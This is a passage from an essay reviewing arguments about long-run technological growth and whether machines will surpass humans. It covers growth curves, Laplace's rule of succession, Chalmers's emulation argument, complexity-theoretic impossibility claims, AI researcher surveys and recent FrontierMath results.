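The mechanism behind the curve is plausible. Any number of people can use the same idea at once, which isn't true of a plough. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a less technical account, gives the example of an economy with one unit each of technology, labour, capital and skills, which produces one unit of output. If people reinvest enough to double all four, output quadruples, because there are twice as many workers and machines and each produces twice as much. With four times the output to reinvest, people can then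 triple each input, and output rises ninefold, from 4 to 36.

### Why the infinity cannot be literal

A finite planet cannot produce infinite output, so the model's prediction that it will must be wrong. The error comes partly from the mathematics, which assumes that innovations arrive in infinitely small steps and spread instantly. Real inventions take time to adopt, and with any delay output can become enormous but not infinite. The model also leaves out the natural resources that a growing economy uses up. When Roodman added them, simulated output shot upwards and then crashed. He concludes that a system whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable, and could end in an explosion, a collapse or a mixture of the two. A good fit to past acceleration is therefore poor evidence that the rise will safely continue.

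An older curve of this kind has already failed. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted hyperbolic growth to 24 estimates of world population over two thousand years, and their curve became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the curve did better than many professional forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s, but population began to fall behind it in about 1993. Birth rates had dropped. Growing wealth used to increase the population, and so the number of people who might have ideas, but families in richer countries became smaller. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that this change helps explain why output per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years, even though world growth accelerated over the last 10,000 years.

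The models of output have also predicted faster growth than the world has had recently. With the values in the table, Hanson's equation implies that the world economy should have doubled about every 13 years at the start of this century. By Roodman's figures, it took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. Roodman checked his own model by fitting it only to the data before a given date and then forecasting the next figure. Nineteenth-century growth was faster than the model predicted, and growth since 1990 has been slower. Hanson's simpler model did better in one such test. Using data up to 1900, it predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and output actually grew 37-fold. But the version Hanson prefers predicted only 22-fold growth.

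The early data are too poor to settle much. Hanson took most of his series from the economic historian Brad DeLong (2026), who calls his own long-run figures "extremely rough numbers, guesstimates, and guesses" in *WEEK 2* of his lecture notes. For most of history, output estimates are largely population estimates multiplied by a subsistence income, so they aren't independent evidence about technology. Roodman conceded in the debate over *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* that with data this bad, elaborate mathematics may give no more insight than an informal argument.

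Better modern data don't settle which curve is right either. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2022) found that productivity, the output people get from given amounts of labour and capital, rises by roughly equal amounts rather than equal percentages. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) report strong evidence for this across countries and periods, and find that professional forecasts fit the same pattern. The choice of curve greatly changes the forecast. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and initially grows by 2% a year. After a century, it reaches 3 if growth is additive and about 7 if growth is exponential. If growth is hyperbolic, with Roodman's value of *B*, it becomes infinite after 91 years.

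All three curves keep rising because none of their equations allows growth to level off, so their agreement that progress will continue isn't a finding. They disagree completely about when progress will reach any given level.

### Curves that flatten

Many things that grow exponentially at first later level off. The standard description is the *logistic* or S-shaped curve, in which the proportional growth rate is *k*(1 − *y*/*L*), where *y* is the current level and *L* is the ceiling. This rate is still 99% of its starting value when *y* is 1% of the ceiling, and 90% when *y* is 10% of it. Someone who sees only the early part of the curve has little chance of estimating the ceiling, or even of noticing that there is one. Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, is known for raising this objection to predictions of runaway technological growth.

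Researchers run into this problem. *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer* fitted logistic curves to the number of scientific publications on various technologies. The fit failed for three technologies, apparently because they were still in the early exponential phase. A trend can also end with little warning. In a comment on *Why are certain trends so precisely exponential?*, Carl Shulman pointed out that gains in the speed at which chips carry out instructions one after another had fallen abruptly within about five years, while progress in genomics had accelerated just as abruptly.

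Shulman's example also suggests the usual reply, that technology as a whole does not have to level off when one technology does. Engineers who can't improve one device may switch to another, and a series of S-curves, each starting from a higher level, can add up to a long rise. The history since the wheel looks much more like this than like a single S-curve. However, a successor may not turn up each time, and the whole series may have a ceiling of its own. The argument still works if that ceiling lies above the human level, but we can't tell whether it does from the shape of the curve so far.

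In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) objects to the charts themselves. The familiar chart of productivity since prehistory is nearly flat until about 1750 and then rises steeply. Nordmann attributes the rise to the spread of capitalism, which brought new markets and a finer division of labour, and he refuses to equate that spread with technological progress. He also doubts that progress is accelerating. His grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power, and he thinks the inventions of his own lifetime have made much less difference.

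He also criticizes the habit of extending Moore's law indefinitely and applying it to other fields. Chips improved so regularly partly because the industry adopted the law as its plan and spent vast sums on meeting it. As an example of careless extrapolation, he cites communication from brain to computer. People could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 in 2006, so enthusiasts concluded that it would be as fast as speech by 2020. They ignored the intense concentration each bit required.

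Nordmann's point about the productivity chart counts against Hanson and Roodman, whose models measure the size of the economy and not technology directly. It is a weaker objection to the argument from the long trend, which requires technology to keep improving but not to accelerate. His grandmother's life is itself an example of rapid progress. An industry plan also does not explain every exponential trend, since Nagy and colleagues found that costs fell exponentially, though more slowly, in industries such as brewing. Some of Nordmann's readers replied with long lists of inventions since the 1950s, and one objected that any such comparison depends on which inventions a person selects, a problem that also affects the readers' lists.

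### Can anyone predict future knowledge?

The philosopher Karl Popper raised a more general objection in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that nobody can predict the course of history scientifically, because it depends strongly on the growth of knowledge, and nobody can predict scientifically what people will discover later. Anyone who could work out a future discovery in detail would already have made it. Popper also warned against treating a trend as a law of nature. Unlike a law, which holds everywhere, a trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it, so one that has lasted for thousands of years can change within a decade. One of his examples was population growth, a trend that changed soon afterwards.

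Forecasters who can't predict the content of a discovery can still predict its effects, much as an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which. Farmer and Lafond raise a version of Popper's worry at the start of their paper, noting that forecasting innovation might seem to be an oxymoron. They answer it with the record of their hindcasts. They could estimate how far the price of a solar panel would fall, and how wrong the estimate might be, without knowing what engineers would invent to lower it.

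This reply works for steady improvement in things people already make, but not for a particular breakthrough. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* found that the breakthrough predictions of MIT's magazine *Technology Review* had done poorly. It suggested that people might predict better by tracking how fast existing components, such as computer chips, were improving. A forecast that machines will surpass humans depends on both kinds of prediction. Cost trends can support the claim that computing will become cheaper, but if intelligent machines also require an idea nobody has had yet, Popper's objection fully applies to predicting when someone will have it.

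### Counting the years without an interruption

Someone who distrusts all these curves could instead count how many years technology has gone without a worldwide interruption. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for turning such a count into a probability. If an event has not happened in any of the last *n* years, and an observer knows nothing else about it, the rule puts the chance that it happens next year at 1/(*n* + 2).

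The rule treats the *hazard rate*, the chance per year that an event happens given that it has not happened yet, as constant but unknown. At the outset, every value of this rate *p* from 0 to 1 counts as equally likely. The average probability of *n* quiet years is the average of (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is 1/(*n* + 1). For *n* + *k* quiet years it is 1/(*n* + *k* + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that *k* more quiet years will follow, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of at least one interruption:

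*k*/(*n* + *k* + 1).

For the next century, *k* is 100, and the result depends almost entirely on where the record begins:

| Start of the record | Quiet years so far | Chance of an interruption in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| The wheel | 5,500 | about 2% |
| Industrialisation, about 1750 | 276 | about 27% |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | 81 | about 55% |

Counting in centuries instead of years makes little difference. After 55 quiet centuries, the chance that the next one will not be quiet is 1/57, still about 2%.

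Either the longest or the shortest record can be justified. Asteroids and giant volcanic eruptions threaten people today much as they did in the Bronze Age, so all 5,500 years are relevant to natural disasters. But nobody had nuclear weapons before 1945, so earlier years give no information about how often people who have them will use them on a scale that stops technological progress. The rule doesn't determine which record to use, because it applies only if all the years are alike in the relevant respect, and someone has to decide whether they are before counting them.

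Another weakness of the 55% figure is that much of it reflects the rule's initial assumption rather than any evidence of danger. The rule starts by treating equally wide ranges of yearly risk as equally likely, so a risk between 90% and 91% is as likely as one between 0% and 1%. With no record at all, *n* is zero, and this assumption alone gives a 99% chance of an interruption within a century. Eighty-one quiet years lower that chance to 55%.

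The 2% figure is also less certain than it looks. The number of quiet years depends on what counts as an interruption. The record since the wheel is unbroken only if we ignore regional collapses and the long periods when the world's best technology hardly improved. The count also has a survivorship bias. If a disaster had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it, so every observer finds a history without extinction, however high the risk was.

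Neither figure is therefore enough for a forecast, which would need separate evidence about each possible cause of an interruption, including how often it has happened, whether people are making it more or less likely, and whether technology could recover from it.

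## Does continued progress imply that machines will surpass humans at everything?

Continued progress does not by itself imply that machines will surpass humans at everything, or even at any particular thing. Even if people kept improving their tools forever without interruption, the improvements could add up to too little to reach the human level. They could also improve only what people do with machines, without machines ever being able to work alone. Some philosophers have offered arguments that, if sound, would rule out both possibilities, while critics reply that some human abilities will stay out of reach.

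### Rising forever without arriving

Machines can keep improving forever without reaching the human level if their gains shrink too fast. If the human level is 1, for example, machines could reach 1/2, then 3/4, then 7/8, and so on, without ever reaching 1. So continued progress might not be enough, though Harris says in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* that people "just need to keep going".

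Machines can surpass humans even if each gain is smaller than the last, as long as all the future gains together exceed the distance to the human level. Suppose successive generations gain 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on of that distance. The third generation reaches 13/12, which is past the human level, and later ones eventually pass any level at all. If the gains instead halve each time (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on), machines never reach the human level. After two generations the halving series stands at 3/4 and the other at 5/6, so someone watching the early machines would struggle to tell which series they belonged to.

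Harris therefore needs another premise, such as Chalmers's premise that each step brings at least some minimum gain, or a reason to think that the limit on machine ability lies above the human level. He offers part of such a reason when he points out that a brain is made of atoms and has general intelligence, which shows that some physical system can reach the human level. It doesn't show that engineers can get there by improving existing machines, and physics may allow far more than engineers ever achieve.

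### People with tools

The second gap is that the historical trend since the wheel measures what people and machines do together. A cart carries far more than a porter, but it needs a driver to see and decide where to go. If that trend continues, it will produce stronger and faster carts, but that is no reason to expect a cart that can drive itself.

Output can even grow without limit while people remain indispensable. A joiner might need ten hours to make a chair by hand, one hour with machines, six minutes with better machines, and so on. Chairs per hour of human work would increase tenfold at each step, but every chair would still need some human work. If that work requires an ability that no machine has, productivity could grow forever without machines surpassing people at that ability.

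Some machines have also taken over part of the driver's job. James Watt's governor kept a steam engine at a steady speed without an attendant at the valve, and Butler was writing about "self-regulating" machines in 1863. The spread of self-regulation is better evidence that machines will surpass humans at everything than the greater strength of carts is. But it has a much shorter history, and the first gap remains, because the share of work that needs a person can keep falling without reaching zero.

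### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, if true, would rule out a permanent shortfall. It says that people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology", provided that research does not effectively cease. The reasoning is that researchers' priorities affect when a capability arrives but not whether it does. A capability that nobody funds may still arrive by an indirect route, or general progress may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. For example, powered flight had defeated well-funded inventors, but two bicycle makers could build a working aeroplane once light petrol engines were available.

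Bostrom gives two ways in which the conjecture could be false. A technology might be consistent with the laws of physics but so difficult that no amount of effort would produce it. Progress would then be like the series 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, which never reaches 1. Alternatively, people might be able to develop a technology but never do it, even though research continues in other fields. Bostrom doesn't try to rule out either possibility, and he allows that a reader may find the underlying idea plausible without believing that it is strictly true. So the conjecture states the premise that Harris needs, but gives only modest support for it.

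Someone can also accept Bostrom's conjecture about what endless research would achieve but still doubt that machines will surpass humans, because they expect research to end before the work is complete, for instance because of a war.

The conjecture supports a conclusion about machines only if two more things are true. First, a machine that matches humans has to be a "possible technology", which the conjecture leaves open. Second, the capabilities have to include doing things *without people*. Otherwise researchers could obtain every capability, such as designing a drug for any disease, using excellent tools that still depended on people.

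### The emulation argument

Chalmers has an argument that addresses both points. By "emulation" he means a simulation of the brain's internal processes that is detailed enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour, and "AI" is again his word for a machine of at least human level. The argument runs:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
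3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.

So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long (that is, within centuries).

If the premises are true, they close both gaps up to the human level. A working copy of a brain would start at the threshold rather than approach it gradually, and it wouldn't need a human driver because it could do the driver's job itself.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. Biologists have found that every organ besides the brain appears to be a machine, and he sees no good evidence that the brain is an exception. For the second premise, he claims that computers can simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes, and that a close enough simulation of them would emulate any machine. The third premise follows from measuring intelligence by behaviour.

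#### Is the brain a machine?

The most direct way to reject the first premise is to accept Descartes's kind of dualism, in which something nonphysical helps control what people do. If engineers could neither emulate nor create this nonphysical part, human-level machines might be impossible. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he thinks there is little evidence that anything nonphysical affects behaviour in a way nobody could emulate. He does not consider the matter entirely settled.

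The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a theorem of Kurt Gödel's shows that humans are superior to any machine. Gödel had proved that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statement of arithmetic unprovable. Lucas imagined a machine that proves theorems by following such rules. It can't prove a certain statement, *G*, but a human mathematician can see that *G* is true. Lucas concluded that the machine isn't the mathematician's equal, and that the same argument applies to every other machine.

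The usual reply is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that *G* is true *if* the rules are consistent, and the machine can prove that "if" statement too. To know that *G* is true, the mathematician must also know that the rules are consistent. That may be feasible for a short list of rules, but nobody knows how to do it for rules complicated enough to reproduce all of a mathematician's reasoning. If Lucas's argument worked, it would rule out human-level machines forever, but few logicians think it works.

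#### Could anyone emulate it?

The physicist Roger Penrose also relies on Gödel, but he draws a narrower conclusion. He thinks the brain is a physical system that uses quantum processes no ordinary computer can reproduce. Chalmers answers that an artificial brain need not be an ordinary computer. If neurons use some exotic physical process, engineers could in principle build devices that use it too. So even if Penrose is right about the brain, his view counts only against ordinary computers and not against all machines, though machines that surpass humans could then take much longer to arrive.

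The logician Selmer Bringsjord argued for a stricter limit, on which a system with the power of an ordinary computer can never create a system with more than that power, and humans have more. In his reply to commentators, Chalmers points out that mice, apes and Einstein could all fall within the power of ordinary computers, which leaves plenty of room for machines more intelligent than Einstein. The mathematical limit also applies only to what a computer can produce from its own resources and digital inputs, so a computer that controlled laboratory equipment could assemble a device that used the exotic physics.

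Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised early AI research, argued that human skill doesn't consist of following explicit rules. An experienced driver, for example, changes gear without consulting a list of instructions. This was a serious objection to the programs of 1972, which followed rules that programmers had written. But Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be a mechanical system that works in some other way, such as a network of simple connected units. Engineers now build artificial networks of that kind and train them on examples, so his objection counted against one method of building intelligent machines but left other methods open.

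Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith raise a more sweeping objection in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that a computer can emulate something only if there is an adequate mathematical model of it. They believe nobody can model the mind well enough because, like the weather and the economy, it is a complex system that is always interacting with its surroundings and changing its own behaviour. If they are right, no computer will ever match human intelligence.

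Their comparison with the weather suggests a reply. Forecasters can't say whether it will rain in Paris a year from today, but their models can generate a realistic year of Parisian weather. Emulation in Chalmers's sense is like the second task. An emulation has to behave as a person might, but it doesn't have to predict what a particular person will do next. A machine with human abilities doesn't even have to work like a brain, as long as it can do the same jobs.

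Landgrebe and Smith could answer that people keep producing new kinds of situation, and that a model built on past behaviour will fail in them. That is a reasonable worry about any given machine. But human brains cope with new situations, so something made of ordinary matter can do it, and engineers can test whether computers can too. Landgrebe and Smith have a case that emulation is very hard, but they haven't shown that it is impossible.

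In a 2017 essay, Kevin Kelly argues that emulating a human brain may be impractical. Enthusiasts for brain emulation rely on the idea that any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation, which Kelly notes is true only with unlimited memory and time. In practice the material matters, and a brain simulated in silicon might think far too slowly to be useful. Engineers could use living tissue instead, but the closer they came to a human brain, the more sensible it would be to produce a human through a nine-month pregnancy.

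Kelly concedes that emulation is possible if we ignore time and storage, but denies that it is practical. The strength of his point depends on how much detail an emulation needs. He is surely right that a simulation of every molecule in a body would run more slowly than the body. If the behaviour depends only on which neurons fire and how their connections change, the simulation could leave out nearly all of those molecules, but nobody yet knows how much it could safely leave out.

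Chalmers isn't very worried about the difficulty because he allows centuries to overcome it. He guesses that by 2100 people will be able to simulate individual brain cells, their connections and the way these change. He allows another century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall layout, and another for the body and its surroundings. He admits that these are "seat-of-the-pants estimates", but a critic who doubted all of them would be disputing only his timeline.

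#### Is behaviour enough?

The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block accept for the sake of argument that engineers might reproduce human behaviour, but deny that this would produce a mind. In Searle's example, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook that tells him which Chinese characters to send out in response to the ones that come in. People outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but the man doesn't understand the messages. Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

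Searle may be right that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but it still answers the letters. The argument from the long trend is about whether machines will outdo humans on some set of measures, and nearly all the measures anyone proposes are measures of performance, such as how many diseases a researcher cures. A machine that cured more of them would surpass the researcher whether or not it understood medicine. Searle's objection matters only if understanding or consciousness is itself one of the measures. In that case, machines might do everything better than people and still not surpass them "at everything".

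Several of Chalmers's commentators thought machines would lack some other essential ingredient of intelligence. Susan Greenfield proposed understanding, Francis Heylighen a body, and Chris Nunn culture. Chalmers replies that engineers can supply whatever proves necessary, by giving a machine a robot body and intelligent company, or by simulating a person's surroundings along with the brain. This would take more resources and probably more time.

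### The evolutionary argument

Chalmers's other argument for human-level machines is shorter:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, people can produce AI before long.

Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight or any understanding of what it was producing. People have both, so they should be able to produce intelligence much faster. They also don't need complete knowledge of how their own minds work to design a machine more intelligent than humans, although the computer scientist Igor Aleksander argued that they would. Like evolution, engineers can do without that knowledge if they breed programs by variation and selection, or train them on examples.

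The second premise is the doubtful one. Carl Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that evolution may have needed extraordinary luck to produce intelligence. Even if intelligent life arises on only one suitable planet in a trillion, everyone who wonders about its origin will live on a planet where evolution succeeded. People would therefore observe the same thing whether the evolution of intelligence was easy or almost impossible, so its success on Earth is little evidence of how hard it was. Engineers who tried to repeat the process might search for billions of years and find nothing.

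Octopuses provide some evidence on the other side. Their ancestors separated from ours long before either had much of a brain, but they also evolved considerable intelligence. If getting that far took a freak accident, it would be surprising for it to have happened twice on one planet. But this is evidence only about reaching the level of intelligence octopuses have, which falls short of arithmetic.

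In his reply, Chalmers relies mainly on the emulation argument and gives the evolutionary argument a secondary role. If evolution needed luck to produce intelligence, one method of building intelligent machines might take too long. That luck would not undermine the claim that such machines are possible, since brains exist however improbable they were.

### From matching humans to exceeding them

So far the arguments lead only to machines that equal humans. To get beyond them, to "AI+", Chalmers argues as follows:

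1. If there is AI, people will have produced it by an extendible method.
2. If they produced it by an extendible method, they will soon have the capacity to extend that method.
3. Extending the method will yield AI+.

An *extendible method* is one that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. The second and third steps follow from this definition, so the argument depends on the first. Chalmers gives biological reproduction as an example of a method that isn't extendible. It creates human-level intelligence, but doing it better doesn't result in more intelligent babies. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution look more promising, because engineers can usually improve a program, learning algorithm or selection process after it first works.

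Brain emulation has the best claim of any method to reach the human level, but it is one of the worst for going beyond it, a problem Chalmers acknowledges. Beyond a certain point, making a copy of a brain more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. Chalmers suggests that emulations would still help indirectly, because researchers could modify them, run them in large groups, or experiment on them to learn how intelligence works, and so find an extendible method.

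They could also run them faster. Harris claims that electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so a machine no cleverer than a team of university researchers would do 20,000 years of their work in a week. The arithmetic is right (a million weeks is about 19,000 years), but he is comparing single components. A computer needs many electronic steps to imitate one event in a neuron, so an emulation would gain much less than a factor of a million and might well run slower than a person. Chalmers doesn't count pure speed as intelligence, but speed would still be on most lists of relevant metrics because employers care how long a job takes.

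All of this assumes that intelligence can exceed the human level. Kelly asks, "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?" One piece of evidence is that humans seem to be the first species on Earth intelligent enough to build a civilisation, and they built one almost as soon as they were able to, on the timescale of evolution. McDermott, who is otherwise a sceptic, grants that it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation were also the maximum possible. The human brain also had to fit through a birth canal and run on the food people could find, restrictions that engineers don't face.

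McDermott objects that no method can be extended without limit, but machines could overtake humans without such a method. Chalmers's argument requires only a method that can be extended slightly beyond the human level, even if it reaches its limit soon afterwards.

### Is learning from people provably hopeless?

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that machine learning, the extendible method that most AI companies use, can't lead to human-level intelligence. Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like machine from examples of human behaviour. They make her task as easy as they can. Her data are perfect, she may use any learning method that anyone will ever invent, and a program that does what she wants is certain to exist.

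Each example pairs a situation *s*, written as a string of *n* bits, with something a human might do in it. Out of the set *B* of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ contains those that humans might show in situation *s*. Ingenia must find a program *A*, no longer than some fixed length, for which

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

The fraction is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. The small margin ε(*n*) may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1/*n*^*d* for some fixed *d*. If there are two possible behaviours and only one is human-like, chance is 50%. With *n* at 100 and *d* at 2, a program that is right 50.01% of the time passes. Ingenia also doesn't have to succeed on every attempt.

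The proof works by contradiction. It uses a known problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which someone receives samples of data and a promise that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts the data perfectly, or no short program predicts them noticeably better than a coin toss. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling the two cases apart is *NP-hard*. If an assumption that nearly all computer scientists accept is true, this means no method can do it in a feasible time once the problem gets large. Now suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could feed it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance and test the resulting program on fresh samples. If the program beat chance, the first case would be true, and if repeated attempts failed, the second would be. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which the assumption rules out, so Ingenia's method can't exist.

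Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that fails in a vast number of situations. They accept, for the purposes of the proof, that human thinking is a form of computation, and they describe building a human-level machine as possible in principle but infeasible. They argue against the claim that such machines are inevitable and will arrive soon.

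The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof. Ingenia's task is described as learning from data on human behaviour, but the proof allows data from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including sources that resemble nothing a human has ever done. A method that learned human behaviour well might be useless on those other sources. It then couldn't solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction. The proof does establish that no method can learn *everything* learnable in a feasible time, which computer scientists had known since the 1980s.

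Guerzhoy shows that the proof is flawed by replacing human behaviour with other tasks. By the same reasoning, computers couldn't learn to recognise the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but they learned to do so in 2012. Nor could they learn the trivial task of telling dark pictures from light ones. The mistake is like arguing that a particular puzzle is hard because it belongs to a family that contains hard puzzles.

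Human behaviour is highly structured. A person playing chess makes legal moves, for example, which rules out most of what a learner might otherwise have to consider. Learning methods also have *inductive biases*, built-in tendencies to look for some patterns before others, and a bias that suits the data can make an otherwise hopeless search easy. The programs that mastered ImageNet had a bias suited to images. Children presumably have biases suited to people, since they learn to behave like those around them from limited examples.

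A defender of the proof could say that human behaviour is almost arbitrary after all, because a person with pen and paper can carry out any procedure, including one designed to produce unpredictable results. Guerzhoy considers someone who enciphers messages with a secret random key. No machine could learn to predict the output without the key, but that failure isn't interesting. A machine with the key could encipher the messages just as well as the person. Surpassing people at a task is different from predicting what they will do. A chess program, for example, can beat every human player without playing like a human. Even a repaired version of the proof would therefore be about imitation. It wouldn't apply to brain emulation either, because a brain scan contains information that examples of behaviour don't.

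Guerzhoy acknowledges that he hasn't proved that learning will succeed. Nobody has shown that human behaviour has the right structure, or that anyone will find the right biases, so whether learning will succeed is still an empirical question.

### What "at everything" requires

Kelly's more basic objection is that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. He argues that intelligence isn't a single scale like loudness. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence, because each is good at different kinds of thinking. A squirrel remembers where it has hidden several thousand acorns, which no human could do. If Kelly is right, Harris is wrong to picture a single line running from a chicken through ordinary people to the mathematician John von Neumann and on to machines.

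But the claim that machines will surpass humans at *everything* makes sense without a single scale. If a machine scores higher than a person on every separate ability, it also scores higher on any weighted average of them, so nobody has to agree on the weights. Kelly's view does make the claim harder to satisfy, because it fails if humans stay ahead in even one ability. His view also means that we can't assume a machine that is good at some mental tasks will be good at the rest. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, but calculators show that this pattern needn't hold for machines. Chalmers, for instance, expects a closer link between intelligence and calculation than between intelligence and wisdom.

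Kelly also argues that no single machine will outdo humans at everything, because every design involves trade-offs. A Swiss army knife does many jobs, but none as well as a dedicated tool. After two centuries of industry, there are machines that can beat any person at running, lifting or cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. This is a fair warning that the process may take a long time, but a weaker argument for a permanent limit. Humans are generalists too, so a general-purpose machine can be worse than every specialised machine at its own task and still be better than every human.

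The long-trend argument may not need a single machine that surpasses humans at everything. Different machines could surpass humans at different abilities until every ability was covered, while people still chose which machine to use for each job and passed the results from one to the next. But choosing and directing are human abilities too. If machines surpassed people at every ability, they would also be better at choosing and directing, and the whole collection could then work as one machine without people directing it.

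## Which human abilities have machines surpassed so far?

By late 2026, machines outperform most human specialists at many precisely defined tasks whose results can be checked, including a few that no human had managed. They haven't surpassed humans at everything, and how close they are depends on which metrics count as relevant.

### What counts as a relevant metric

Whether a program that proves theorems has surpassed a mathematician depends on the measure. A program that finds one brilliant proof in a hundred attempts can win on *peak performance*, meaning the best thing each has ever done, but it loses on *reliability* because it failed the other 99 times. An employer would also care about *cost*, and might accept those failures if each attempt cost a dollar.

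*Breadth* is another measure. The program might prove theorems better than the mathematician but be unable to run a seminar. *Physical skill* is a separate measure, since a program without a body can't do even simple physical tasks such as cleaning a blackboard.

In some roles, being human is part of the service. A court wants human jurors, and many patients want a person to give them bad news. If such roles count, the claim that machines will surpass humans at everything is false by definition, so surveys of AI researchers tend to leave them out.

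### How much the wording matters

The longest series of these surveys comes from the research project AI Impacts, which published its latest round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The round before it shows how much depends on the wording. In late 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked researchers about two milestones:

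- *Human-level machine intelligence* (the survey has "high-level") arrives when unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers.
- *Full automation of labour* arrives when unaided machines can do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers.

Both definitions concern what is feasible, not what is adopted. The forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, 69 years later. The two dates should be close, since occupations are made up of tasks and a machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation.

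To get each date, the researchers fitted a curve to each respondent's three pairs of a year and a probability, then averaged the curves. A different random group answered each question, so no respondent had to make the two dates consistent.

Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap, but they offer several possibilities. Respondents may have thought of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. They had also just considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder. Finally, only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science "continues without major negative disruption". This assumption is a version of Chalmers's "absent defeaters", so some of the 69-year gap could come from people who expect a setback, though they would have to be very pessimistic to account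 for all of it.

Forecasts of human-level machine intelligence can vary widely even when they use the same definition. Answers from respondents who named the year by which it would reach a given probability implied a 50% chance within 17 years, compared with 34 years for those who gave the probability for a given year.

| Survey | 50% date for every task | 50% date for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
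| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The figures for 2024 appear in the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The researchers answered in December 2024, so their forecasts were more than 18 months old at publication and did not reflect the models described below. About 10% of those invited replied. The sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which have been publishing less in the journals and conferences where AI Impacts found its names. On the other hand, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field.

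The predicted date for machines to surpass humans at tasks hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, but then moved 18 years closer over two surveys. Repeated shifts in the same direction suggest that forecasters had been underestimating the pace of progress, though they may also have overreacted to ChatGPT.

The survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used a weaker definition, asking when machines would *collectively* do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. A collection of specialised machines could meet that standard while still being worse than the median worker at almost one task in ten, and worse than the best people at every task.

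### Mathematics

Machines seem to have become able to prove theorems that top journals would publish before they could wire a new house, the reverse of the order that researchers expected in the 2023 survey. The researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to wire a house within 17 years and to prove such theorems within 22. When asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they chose computing and mathematical jobs more often than any other kind.

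FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 Tier 4 problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on a corrected set of problems, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* (2026). The latest figure is 98% for GPT-6 Astra, reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

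By September 2026, AI systems had solved every FrontierMath Tier 4 problem at least once, and Epoch declared the test saturated, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). A saturated test no longer measures differences between strong models.

GPT-5.4 Pro's results on FrontierMath show no sign that OpenAI's access to the benchmark raised the model's score. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the solutions to 28 of the original 48 problems, but the model solved 55% of the problems that Epoch AI had kept from the company and only 25% of the others. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

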